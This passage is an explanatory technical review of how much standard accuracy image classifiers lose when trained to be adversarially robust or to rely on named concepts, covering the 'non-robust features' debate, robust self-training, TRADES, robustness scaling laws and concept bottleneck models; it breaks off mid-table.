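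Non-robust features don't always make robust training less accurate. Ilyas and colleagues illustrated a similar case in which some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Robust training finds it, whereas ordinary training finds a classifier that is accurate but fragile. Results for Gaussian (bell-curve) data may also fail to carry over to photographs. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) reports that training against an arbitrarily strong adversary can still give perfect standard accuracy on a task with such data, even when the attack leaves almost all the data effectively mislabelled. Nothing similar happens with the photographs in CIFAR-10.

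Ilyas and colleagues concluded from their experiments and analysis that robust and interpretable models will need "human priors" in their training. They reasoned that ordinary training treats ears and tails like any other predictive pattern, so an adversarial example is a mistake only relative to a human idea of which pictures are alike. If a network relies on patterns that people can't recognise, an explanation in terms of ears and tails will be easy to follow but will leave out part of what the network used. Developers can't fix this by explaining the finished model better, so they have to change what it learns. From 2020, other researchers tried to do this with models built on named concepts.

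If this account is right, holding a system to features people endorse lowers its accuracy by discarding real information, although the loss could be small where the endorsed features carry the same information.

### Bugs as well as features

The online journal *Distill* invited researchers to respond and published six comments in August 2019. The disagreement was over what the results meant. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that no attempt to replicate the results failed, and that two commenters who were initially sceptical rebuilt the relabelling experiments themselves and got the same effect.

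The tiny changes might have contained faint traces of visible features. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. After random relabelling, the feature's original value no longer predicts the label, but the attack shifts it slightly towards the new label each time, and a network can learn from that shift. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this leakage by training a simple classifier on the relabelled CIFAR-10 pictures with only ten features, all of them provably robust. It scored 23.5% after random relabelling, where chance is 10%. Leakage could therefore explain at least a quarter of the above-chance accuracy in that version, and a more complex classifier might have found more. After fixed relabelling, the classifier scored 6.81%, which is below chance, so leakage doesn't explain the 43.7%. In *Discussion and Author Responses*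 (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original researchers replied that they had designed the fixed version partly to rule out leakage.

In another comment, Eric Wallace showed that a network can also learn to classify real test pictures when trained only on another model's errors, or only on its guesses about an unrelated dataset. The relabelling result may be one case of a broader effect, in which wrong labels pass on what the first model learned. The original researchers agreed, and argued that this supports their view, because a second network could not do well on new photographs unless the first had learned something that holds for them. They gave the example of a model that labels green pictures "frog", which often works because a green background helps predict frogs.

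Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples carry no useful feature. He searched for changes that would fool one network but not ten others trained from different random starting points. These changes fooled the target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, while standard attacks fooled a new network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the fixed relabelling experiment with these changes, the new network's accuracy on correct labels was 2.5%, compared with 23.7% for standard attacks under the same settings.

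Nakkiran also built a task with no non-robust features in any reasonable sense. Every picture is almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel on this task. A large network was robust after one pass through the data, but after he trained it until it had memorised the wrong labels, it failed on almost every picture after a change of 0.01. Here the fragility came from overfitting, and stopping training early avoided it without sacrificing useful information.

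The original researchers answered that they had claimed fixing the bugs wouldn't be enough, because useful non-robust features also exist. They said they had never meant that all adversarial examples are features.

Crawford and colleagues measured how common each kind of adversarial example is. They attacked one network and checked whether the same examples also changed the predictions of four others of the same design, trained from different starting points. If the other networks' outputs hardly changed, they counted the example as a bug. On CIFAR-10, when each pixel could change by at most 1/255, 64.3% of successful attacks on an ordinary network moved the other networks' outputs by less than a tenth of the typical gap between two classes. The share was 39.6% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. So very small attacks depend largely on bugs, while attacks of the size most robustness research uses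 depend on features.

The two kinds also differ in what it takes to remove them. Sharpness-aware minimization is a training method that makes a network tolerate small changes to its own parameters instead of to its input. Crawford and colleagues found that it removed many of the bugs, and robust accuracy at 1/255 rose from 66.5% to 79.1%. Earlier work had found that the method improves robustness without reducing standard accuracy. But it left the non-robust features as easy to reverse as in an ordinary network. An attack needed an average change of 0.013 per pixel in both cases, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network. So developers can get some robustness without losing accuracy, and the loss comes from the part of robustness that concerns predictive features.

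### Signal, noise or artefact

A pattern that several networks agree on is more than one network's quirk, but it may still not belong to the objects in the pictures, since networks of one design may all share a quirk. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner argued that the debate needed a third category besides signal and noise, the artefact. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, is useful for prediction because it reliably indicates where the light is coming from, but the lens and the light produce it together and it was never in the scene. Someone who didn't know about lenses could easily mistake it for an object.

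A pattern may also be real even if people can't see it. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor, so plumage that looks dull to people may look vivid to them. A biologist who dismissed the extra colours would fail to understand the birds' courtship. Buckner speculated that programs that predict how proteins fold may depend on comparable patterns, spread over the whole molecule and too complex for people to grasp. If so, science would lose accurate predictions under a rule against using such patterns.

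Buckner proposed two tests. The first is to check whether very different methods find the same pattern, as sociologists do when they ask the same question in several kinds of survey. The second is to change the pattern and see whether the thing it predicts also changes. If it does, the pattern is not a mere artefact. He added that whether a pattern counts as an artefact can depend on the purpose, since a film director may want lens flares.

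Li and colleagues ran a test of the first kind. They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 the way Ilyas and colleagues had, and trained networks on each by four methods. One was ordinary training on labels. In the other three, which use no labels, the network learns to match altered copies of the same picture, fill in hidden patches, or remove added noise. They then put a simple classifier on top of each network and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieves on the original pictures. In the worst of the four methods, this ratio was 0.791 for the robust version and 0.307 for the non-robust version. Adversarial examples also transferred well between network designs trained on labels, but badly between training methods. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts", which help with one way of learning and are nearly useless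 for others.

The low score may also come from how the network was trained. A network that learns to fill in hidden patches gains almost nothing from a pattern too faint to see, because getting it wrong barely changes the pixels. It may therefore fail to learn the pattern even if the pattern is a true sign of the class. The test shows that non-robust features are of narrow use, but it doesn't show that they are false. Li and colleagues call them "not real features", yet the features still predict the label on new photographs from the same source.

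### What a model loses by ignoring the patterns

The expected loss of accuracy depends on which position is right. If non-robust features are knowledge, a model that doesn't use them should be less accurate wherever the task comes up. If they are shortcuts, the loss should shrink, or become a gain, when the images come from a different source or the task changes.

In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random relabelling experiment on five sets of medical scans and tissue images. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images where chance accuracy is 11%, a network trained only on non-robust features reached 59.24%. Some of that accuracy may come from leakage, as Goh found for CIFAR-10. The researchers then compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones on ordinary test images and on images they had degraded with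 changes such as blur, noise and altered contrast.

| Dataset and test images | All features | Mainly robust features | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, ordinary | 88.55% | 76.08% | −12.47 |
| PathMNIST, degraded | 24.89% | 45.78% | +20.89 |
| OctMNIST (retinal scans), ordinary | 82.90% | 72.60% | −10.30 |
| OctMNIST (retinal scans), degraded | 27.72% | 60.90% | +33.18 |

The same restriction makes a network less accurate at a hospital whose images resemble the training images, but more accurate at one whose images are of lower quality. This reversal appeared in four of the five datasets. The degradation was artificial, however, and training on similarly degraded images might have helped the ordinary networks too. Images from a second hospital would be a better test.

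Non-robust features sometimes mislead even on unaltered pictures from the usual source. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared an ordinary and a robust network on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The ordinary network alone was right on 10.00% of them, and the robust network alone on 4.28%. The accuracy cost of 5.72 points is therefore a net figure, combining the correct answers the robust network lost with those it gained. When the researchers filtered out fine detail, the ordinary network recovered the right answer on up to 31.8% of the pictures that only the robust network had got right. Some of this recovery is to be expected, since any two networks disagree on some pictures, and the ordinary network's score can only improve on a group chosen because it got every picture wrong. Trimming 2% from the edges of the photographs removed about a third of the pictures from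 that group, but about as many others took their place.

The two views differ on how much the benchmark points lost to the alignment tax matter. If the points reflect knowledge, customers lose something they could have used, and a rival who keeps it has a real advantage. An advantage based on shortcuts may last only as long as customers' tasks resemble the benchmark. The medical results suggest that one model can rely on both knowledge and shortcuts. Mouton and colleagues note that nobody yet knows whether doctors would prefer the more accurate network or the one that performs better on poor images and is easier to interpret.

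## From 2020: how much of the cost better data, training and compute remove

A classifier that gives up some predictive patterns can still be accurate if it learns enough from the features that remain. People seem to manage this, since they label small photographs well and hardly notice a change within ε. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues concluded that an accurate and robust classifier must exist, because a person is one. Tsipras and colleagues had doubted in 2018 that people are that good on these datasets. If Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues are right, the pictures themselves don't make the loss of accuracy unavoidable, and the remaining question is how much data and compute a developer needs to avoid it.

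### Classes that lie far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, made a similar argument without relying on people. They measured the distance between two pictures as the largest difference in any one pixel value, the same measure used to limit the adversary to ε. For each picture, they found the closest training picture with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

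| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes, training pictures | Smallest distance, test to training pictures | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

(For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, they left out a handful of very noisy pictures and duplicates with conflicting labels.)

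Suppose that any two pictures from different classes are at least 2r apart, and that a classifier gives each input the label of the closest picture. If an adversary changes every pixel of a picture by less than r, the result is still within r of the original and more than r from every picture in another class. The classifier is therefore always right, with or without an attack. For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, more than three times the usual limit on pixel changes (ε).

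The artificial task from 2018 isn't separated in this way. Its bell curves extend without limit, so examples with opposite labels can be arbitrarily close, and its strong feature sometimes indicates the wrong label. Its theorem also applies only if the adversary can move each weak feature by the full distance between the centres of the two classes. In the image datasets, ε is only a fraction of the distance between classes.

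However, the theorem gives no practical way to learn the accurate and robust classifier it shows to exist. The classifier in the proof depends on every picture that could occur in each class, and a developer has only a sample. Under separation, pictures from different classes are never very close, but pictures from the same class can still be far apart. A new photograph of a truck could easily be closer, pixel by pixel, to a training picture of a ship than to any truck in the training set.

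Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that the difficulty lies in learning. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network labelled 99.8% of the training pictures correctly, and 93.5% under attack. What it had learned carried over poorly to the test pictures, where it scored 83.5%, and 43.5% under attack. On SVHN, adding dropout raised the adversarially trained network's standard accuracy from 91.7% to 93.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.2% to 57.9%, while an ordinary network with dropout had a standard accuracy of 96.7%. On CIFAR-10, dropout added 1.7 points of standard accuracy but did not improve robustness.

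### How a correct example can make a model worse

Adversarial training adds altered pictures with correct labels, so it is surprising that it can make a model less accurate on ordinary pictures. Raghunathan and colleagues showed how this can happen in a model with three inputs. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to predict a number. The true weights of the first two inputs are 1 and 0. The only training example has zeros for both inputs, so it determines only the third weight.

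Many sets of weights fit this example. Training picks the set with the smallest sum of squares, in which the first two weights are 0. The first is then wrong by 1 and the second is right. The model's average squared error on new data is the sum of each weight's squared error times the variance of its input. If the variances are 1 and 10, the error is 1² × 1 + 0² × 10 = 1.

Now we add an example with inputs 1, 1 and 0 and the correct answer, 1. The first two weights must add up to 1, and the smallest such pair is 0.5 and 0.5. Each of these weights is wrong by 0.5, so the error is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75. Although the new example is correct, training splits the weight equally between the first two inputs, and the second, whose weight should be 0, varies a lot.

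If both inputs had a variance of 1, the extra example would have lowered the error to 0.5. A further example that determined both weights would have brought it to zero. This loss disappears with enough data, unlike the loss in the 2018 theorem. Training data similarly leave a deep network's weights undetermined, because the network has enough parameters to fit the same pictures in many ways.

On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the accuracy cost of adversarial training shrank as they added labelled pictures. Tsipras and colleagues had seen the opposite trend: adversarial training helped on small subsets and hurt on full datasets. In a theoretical analysis, also from 2020, Yifei Min and colleagues found that the gap first widens and then narrows as data are added, which allows for both trends. They checked this only in simulations.

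### Robust self-training

Robust self-training, which several groups proposed in 2019, supplements expensive labelled photographs with plentiful unlabelled ones. The developer first trains an ordinary network on the labelled pictures and uses it to predict labels for the rest. The developer then trains a second network on both sets, using ordinary and altered versions of the pictures. The second network learns robustness from the altered pictures, and the first network's predicted labels keep it accurate on ordinary ones.

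Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the method removes the trade-off for linear models like the one above, provided the answers are noise-free and unlabelled data are unlimited. Its error on ordinary inputs is never higher than that of ordinary training, and its error under attack is no higher than its error on ordinary inputs. The unlabelled data help because they show how much each input varies, and so which mistakes in the weights matter. In the three-input example, the same principle means choosing the weights that keep predictions as close as possible to the first model's, instead of the smallest weights. The first two weights become 10/11 and 1/11, and the error falls to 0.09.

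They then tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled pictures and ε = 8/255.

| Training method | Unlabelled pictures | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The unlabelled pictures raised both accuracies of the robust network. They also helped the ordinary network, so with equal data the accuracy cost fell from 7.9 points to 4.6. Comparing the robust network with the first row would understate the cost at 3.4 points. The proof for linear models doesn't fully carry over to deep networks.

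Training models to ignore some changes that people ignore did not reduce accuracy. When Raghunathan and colleagues let the adversary rotate pictures by up to 30 degrees and shift them by about a tenth of their width, adversarial training raised standard accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust self-training raised it to 95.8%. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on which human judgement developers build in, and it is large when models must ignore small changes to every pixel.

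### A dial between the two accuracies

Developers can also choose how much accuracy to give up. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) split a classifier's error under attack into its ordinary error and its boundary error. The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that a change within ε can push across the boundary to another label. The adversarially trained network in the table above has an ordinary error of 12.7% and a boundary error of 41.5%.

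Their training method, TRADES, has a separate term for each part:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L\big(f(x),\,y\big)+\beta\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L\big(f(x),\,f(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

Here f(x) is the network's prediction, and L measures how far that prediction is from the label or from another prediction. The first term rewards correct answers on ordinary pictures. The second penalises the network for changing its answer when the picture changes slightly, whether or not the answer was right. The number β sets the balance between the two terms.

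On CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowered a network's standard accuracy by 4.3 points, from 91.3% to 87.0%, and raised its robust accuracy by 18.2 points, from 26.5% to 44.7%. Raising β further, to 5, lowered standard accuracy by another 5.3 points, to 81.7%, but raised robust accuracy by only 5.9 points, to 50.6%. On MNIST, at ε = 0.1, varying β over the same range changed standard accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

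A new method that improves one kind of accuracy and lowers the other may therefore have only changed the balance between them. Robust self-training combined with TRADES improved both, reaching 89.7% standard and 63.1% robust accuracy, compared with 84.0% and 55.4% for TRADES on the labelled pictures alone.

Hongyang Zhang and colleagues had illustrated the conflict with points on a line whose labels alternate in stripes of width ε. The accurate classifier fails on every point under attack, while one that always gives the same answer is right half the time with or without an attack. Zhang later helped Yang and colleagues measure real image datasets, where they found no such stripes.

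### How much data robustness can take

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, proved that learning a robust classifier can require a hopelessly large amount of data even when a perfect one exists. In their task, each example has 16 large features, each +1 or −1. An arbitrary table assigns a label to each of the 65,536 combinations, so seeing some of them gives no clue about the rest. Each example also has one tiny feature whose sign always matches the label.

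An ordinary classifier can use the tiny feature to be right every time. An adversary can erase that feature, so a robust classifier has to learn the table. 1,024 training examples cover at most one combination in 64, and the classifier has to guess on the rest, which limits its robust accuracy to 50.8%. Each additional large feature doubles the size of the table. In the model by Schmidt and colleagues, the number of examples needed grew only with the square root of the number of features.

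Photographs are far less extreme, but Prach and Lampert found something similar in CIFAR-10. They removed the 512 directions in which the pictures vary most, leaving about 2% of the variation, and an ordinary network still reached about 85% test accuracy. When they kept only the 16 directions with the most variation, accuracy was about 43%. So much of the easily learned signal is too faint for a robust classifier to use.

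They also varied the amount of training data, using networks whose design guarantees a minimum level of robustness. Each doubling of the data added about 5 points of guaranteed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Extra compute alone helped less and soon stopped helping. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that more training pictures also helped a newer type of network, lowering errors on both ordinary and attacked test pictures.

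### The scaling laws of 2024

By then researchers had a way around the shortage of photographs, which was to generate them. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic pictures in the style of CIFAR-10. They then fitted formulas that predict a network's loss under adversarial training. For synthetic pictures of perfect quality, one of these is

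$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E$$

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that remains however large they become.

They used these formulas to choose a network and dataset that would make good use of their compute. The resulting network had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, about three points above the previous record, and a standard accuracy of 93.68%. They trained it on 300 million different synthetic pictures, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

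The formulas also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, which is about where the researchers put human performance. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, about a billion times the compute of their best network. That would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Extrapolating that far is uncertain, and the estimate assumes the training methods and network designs of 2024.

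To find out why accuracy would level off, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked test pictures that had fooled their network. Assuming people would label all the other attacked pictures correctly, average human accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. The researchers judged that 727 of the pictures no longer fitted their original label. Some had become unrecognisable. In others, such as an altered picture of a horse, people clearly saw a different class, often the one the network had chosen.

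At ε = 8/255, the assumption that the label stays the same therefore fails for about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set. Without those pictures, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49% and the human figure is 96.46%. Removing them was bound to raise the human figure, because the team had identified them partly by people's mistakes. There were also only three raters. The attacks targeted the network, so people might do worse against attacks designed for them.

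The result also weakens the argument from separated classes. The altered horse is still closer, pixel by pixel, to the original photograph than to any picture of another class in the dataset. The ideal classifier in Yang and colleagues' proof would therefore still label it "horse" when people see something else. It would count as perfectly robust but disagree with the human judgement that ε is meant to represent.

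### The best robust classifiers in 2026

Progress on the standard benchmarks has slowed since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared ordinary models with 186 models from RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust classifiers. In July 2026, the newest model in the ranking was from 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model had the same design as Bartoldson and colleagues' best, with an extra processing step added after training, and had 93.6% standard and 75.28% robust accuracy.

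The table compares these results with earlier ones and with a method from *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) that uses no extra pictures. All the robust networks are wide residual networks, a common design for image classifiers, though their sizes differ. The 2017 and 2020 tests used weaker attacks than the later ones, so their robust accuracies are somewhat inflated.

| CIFAR-10 classifier, ε = 8/255 | Extra pictures | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
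|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 2017 | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Robust self-training, 2020 | 500,000 unlabelled | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Scaling-law network, 2024 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Robust Alignment, 2026 | None | 87.54% | 51.76% |

An ordinary network of this design scores about 96.0%, according to Bunzel. With only the 50,000 original training pictures, nine years of better methods have made robust networks more robust but barely more accurate on ordinary pictures. They still score about 8.5 points lower than the ordinary network. With 300 million synthetic pictures, the gap is about 2.3 points. That is probably an underestimate, because the ordinary network didn't train on the synthetic pictures, which might have made it more accurate too. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model of any design scores 99.5%.

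Some of the remaining loss may still come from wasteful training. Wang and colleagues studied training pictures that a network labels correctly but would mislabel after a very small change. Weakening the attacks on these pictures hardly affected the network's final robustness and, with the right setting, improved its standard accuracy. Their method combines this finding with a training term that makes the network's predictions change smoothly between altered copies of a picture. For the network in the table, the full method gained only 0.05 points of standard accuracy and 0.8 points of robust accuracy over their own run of standard adversarial training.

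On ImageNet, where ε is usually 4/255, the most robust model in Bunzel's comparison had 78.80% standard and 62.12% robust accuracy. The best ordinary model had 91.00% standard accuracy, but it differs in many ways besides robustness. The standard accuracy of the 30 robust ImageNet models was on average 8.5 points lower than that of ordinary networks of the same design. That average includes older models, and the mean standard accuracy of robust models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. The ordinary counterparts of all 30 had a median of 83.1%. Many of these counterparts were trained with older methods, so the gap between robust models and newer ordinary networks may be larger.

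Better design and training account for part of the improvement on ImageNet. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) includes tests of robust classifiers on the same 1,000 ImageNet pictures. A 2020 network with 69 million parameters had 70.5% standard and 40.0% robust accuracy. A 2023 network with 29 million parameters had 73.4% and 50.1%, and a 2024 network with 88 million had 79.1% and 53.1%. The 2024 network's standard accuracy was about four points below Bunzel's median for ordinary networks. Because the tests used so few pictures, each of these figures could be off by two or three points.

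### What developers now pay

Developers have removed most of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 by using more data and compute. The loss fell from about eight points to two or three, while the number of training pictures rose 6,000-fold. Each training step also takes about nine times as much compute as in ordinary training. On ImageNet the loss is still roughly four points or more, depending on the model and the baseline.

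More data restores most of the accuracy that robust classifiers lose by ignoring patterns people can't see. The features that survive small changes to a picture must therefore contain much of the same information, in a form that takes far more examples to learn. If the information were only in the ignored patterns, more data would not restore the accuracy. The last few points of accuracy might depend on information found only in those patterns, or still more data might recover them.

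These figures are for networks that still misclassify about a quarter of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures and more than a third of attacked ImageNet pictures. A developer who needs fewer failures has to give up more accuracy or pay for a larger training run. Bunzel suggests that a business might accept a loss of two points as an insurance premium but find a model unusable if it lost ten. On CIFAR-10, a developer with enough compute can now keep the loss to about two points, but one with only the original photographs still loses close to ten.

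## From 2020: models made to use named concepts or human perception

A robust classifier ignores changes that people ignore, but it can still recognise a boat by the water around it. From 2020, researchers restricted classifiers more directly to features that people endorse. Some built models that must predict the label from named concepts, such as "striped chest". Others trained networks to rely on the same parts of a picture as people do. Both groups reported little or no loss of accuracy. However, later tests showed that much of the named-concept models' accuracy came from information that the names don't describe.

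### Why the concept list limits accuracy

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. A concept predictor g turns the input x into a score for each concept on a fixed list, and a label predictor f computes the label from those scores alone:

$$\hat c = g(x),\qquad \hat y = f(\hat c)$$

Developers train the model on pictures that have concept labels as well as the usual label. Users can then read the concept scores behind a prediction and change them. If the model has missed a bird's striped chest, a user can correct that score and get a new prediction. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What Matters* that some systems built on language models have the same design. The language model answers a fixed set of questions, and a rule turns the answers into a decision.

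The label predictor never sees the picture. Even if it received the true value of every concept, its accuracy could be at most

$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\max_{y} P(y\mid c)\right]$$

where c is the combination of concept values for a picture. For each combination, the best guess is the label that most often goes with it, and that guess is wrong for all other pictures with the same combination. Suppose two equally common sparrows match on every listed concept. No label predictor can then be right about more than half of them, however clear the photographs are. A list of three yes-or-no concepts has only eight combinations, so a model could name at most eight of 200 equally common species and would be right at most 4% of the time. More photographs don't raise this limit, but a better list does.

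The limit applies only if each score shows only whether the concept is present. In practice, scores are usually decimals between 0 and 1, and the difference between 0.83 and 0.84 can carry information about the species that is unrelated to the concept. This is one form of leakage, and it lets a model exceed the limit.

### Little loss in 2020

Researchers had tried concept models by 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon outperformed them, and many came to believe that using named concepts reduces accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried again with modern networks on two tasks. One was to grade the severity of knee arthritis on a four-level scale, using 36,369 x-ray examples and ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other was to identify bird species using CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112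 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape.

They trained the two parts separately, one after the other, or jointly. Joint training minimises

$$\sum_{i}\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\,y_i\big)+\lambda\sum_{j}L_C\big(g_j(x_i),\,c_{ij}\big)\Big]$$

where L_Y penalises wrong labels, L_C penalises wrong concepts, and λ sets how much the concepts count. With λ at zero, this is ordinary training. In the table, the x-ray error is the root-mean-square error on a scale from 0 to 3, so lower is better.

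| Model | X-ray error | Bird accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 82.5% |
| Ordinary network that also learns to predict the concepts | 0.425 | 83.8% |
| Concept bottleneck, parts trained jointly | 0.418 | 80.1% |
| Concept bottleneck, parts trained one after the other | 0.418 | 75.7% |
| Concept bottleneck, parts trained separately | 0.435 | 76.0% |

On x-rays, the concept models did slightly better than the ordinary network. Radiologists assess these concepts when they assign the grade, so the concepts cover nearly everything that determines it. On birds, the best concept model scored 2.4 points below the ordinary network and 3.7 points below the network in the second row. The second comparison is fairer because that network learned from the same concept labels but didn't have to base its predictions on them.

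The smallest loss came from a model whose scores were only loosely tied to the named concepts. For birds, Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01, so the label could reshape the concept scores during training. When they corrected wrong concepts using the recorded labels, the other bird models became more accurate, but this one did not. They suspected this was partly because of how they had to insert the corrected scores. A variant that did respond to corrections reached 77.6%, so a developer who wants users to be able to correct the model loses 4.9 points instead of 2.4. On x-rays, where they normally used a λ of 1, a model with a λ of 0.01 did slightly worse after they gave it the true concepts. Its label predictor had learned to use scores that no longer matched the named concepts.

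### Extra information beside the concepts

Few tasks have a list of concepts as complete as the one for knee x-rays. Later models therefore added a side path that passes more information from the picture to the label predictor. A concept embedding model, for example, computes two sets of numbers for each concept and gives the label predictor a blend of the two, weighted by the concept's score. The numbers have no agreed meaning and can encode anything in the picture that helps predict the label. With a side path, a model can often match an ordinary network's accuracy whatever concepts are on the list, but it could also ignore the concepts completely.

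Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, proposed a score for how little a model relies on its side path. They run the model normally and then run it again with the side information for each picture replaced by its distribution over the training data, which reveals nothing about that picture. The score is the share of test inputs that get the same answer both times:

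$$\text{SIS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[y_i=\bar y_i\right]$$

Here yᵢ is the normal answer for input i, and ȳᵢ is the answer without the side information. A score of 60% means that removing the side information changes 40% of the answers.

Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even when the task was to add two handwritten digits and the concepts were the digits. Ordinary training does not favour using the concepts when a model can be equally accurate without them. Debot and Marra then penalised disagreement between the two answers during training. In one model that predicted from facial attributes whether a celebrity looked young, the penalty lowered accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75%, and most of the weight in the label predictor moved from unnamed numbers to concepts such as grey hair.

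A side path can also make up for a label predictor that is too simple. Many concept models use a linear predictor because its weights show people how much each concept counts. Suppose a bird belongs to species A when exactly one of two concepts applies (an "exclusive or"), and all four combinations are equally common. A linear predictor starts from a constant b, adds w₁ if the first concept applies and w₂ if the second does, and predicts A if the total is above zero.

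If neither concept applies, the output should be "not A", so b must be below zero. If only one applies, the output should be "A", so w₁ + b and w₂ + b must both be above zero. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and because b is negative, w₁ + w₂ + b is even larger. The predictor therefore incorrectly outputs "A" when both concepts apply. It can be right on at most three of the four combinations, or 75% of birds, even though the two concepts completely determine the species.

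With a side path, the network can compute "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first" from the picture and pass both to the linear predictor, which adds them and is always right. The side path only combines information already in the concepts, in a way the linear predictor couldn't.

Debot and Marra found the same thing in the digit task. Models with simple predictors were accurate only when they depended on the side path. A model that chooses among several logical rules can in principle avoid this. After Debot and Marra changed how such a model learned its rules, it was almost perfectly accurate and hardly used the side path. The accuracy loss in that task therefore came from the form of the predictor, and a richer form that people can still read removed it.

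### Models that work with meaningless concepts

Concept labels are expensive, since a list of 100 concepts needs 100 labels for every picture. Many developers now generate the list with a language model and label the pictures with a vision-language model, which measures how well a picture matches a phrase. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed that some of the resulting models do not rely on the listed concepts.

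The trouble arises when both parts are linear. The concept predictor multiplies the network's description of the picture, h(x), by a matrix W_c, and the label predictor multiplies the result by another matrix, W_f. But

$$W_f W_c\,h(x)=W\,h(x)$$

for a single matrix W. If the list is long enough, the two steps can reproduce any ordinary linear classifier, whatever the concepts are called. Tapli and colleagues trained such models on 100 ImageNet classes with random strings of letters as concepts, and again with terms from Roman law. Both versions scored above 85%.

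They then added a simple non-linear step to the concept predictor to keep the two parts from collapsing into one. Accuracy with meaningless words fell to about 25 points below accuracy with relevant concepts. It was still near 60%, compared with 1% for guessing, so even the scores for meaningless words contained a lot of information about the class. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model uses its concepts.

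### Where the accuracy on bird photographs comes from

CUB is the usual test for concept models, and 72 of the 123 papers that Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed used it. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the accuracy on CUB can be explained by the concepts.

In the original dataset, one online worker marked the attributes of the bird in each photograph. Koh and colleagues replaced these marks with a majority vote for each species, so every photograph of a species had the same 112 labels. This removes many mistakes, but it also labels a bird's legs in photographs where they are hidden. A network that recognises the species can then get every concept right by inferring it from the species, without detecting it in the photograph.

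The species labels agree with the worker's marks for about 82% of photograph-concept pairs. Common models match the species labels about 95% of the time, which suggests that they often predict attributes typical of the species but not visible in the photograph.

Saralajew and colleagues next trained classifiers to name the species from the worker's marks, without the photograph. The best classifier was right 37.5% of the time, compared with reported accuracies of more than 70% for common concept models.

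Some of the difference comes from information that bypasses the concept scores. A concept embedding model trained on the species labels was right 76.9% of the time, but a simple classifier given only its concept scores was right 69.7% of the time. When the researchers trained both on the worker's marks instead, accuracy was 67.5% and 52.2%.

The rest must come through the scores. To find out how, the researchers limited how much of the picture each score could depend on. They used networks that process small square patches and set each concept's score by its best-matching patch. A simple classifier then predicted the species from the scores.

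| What each concept score can depend on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
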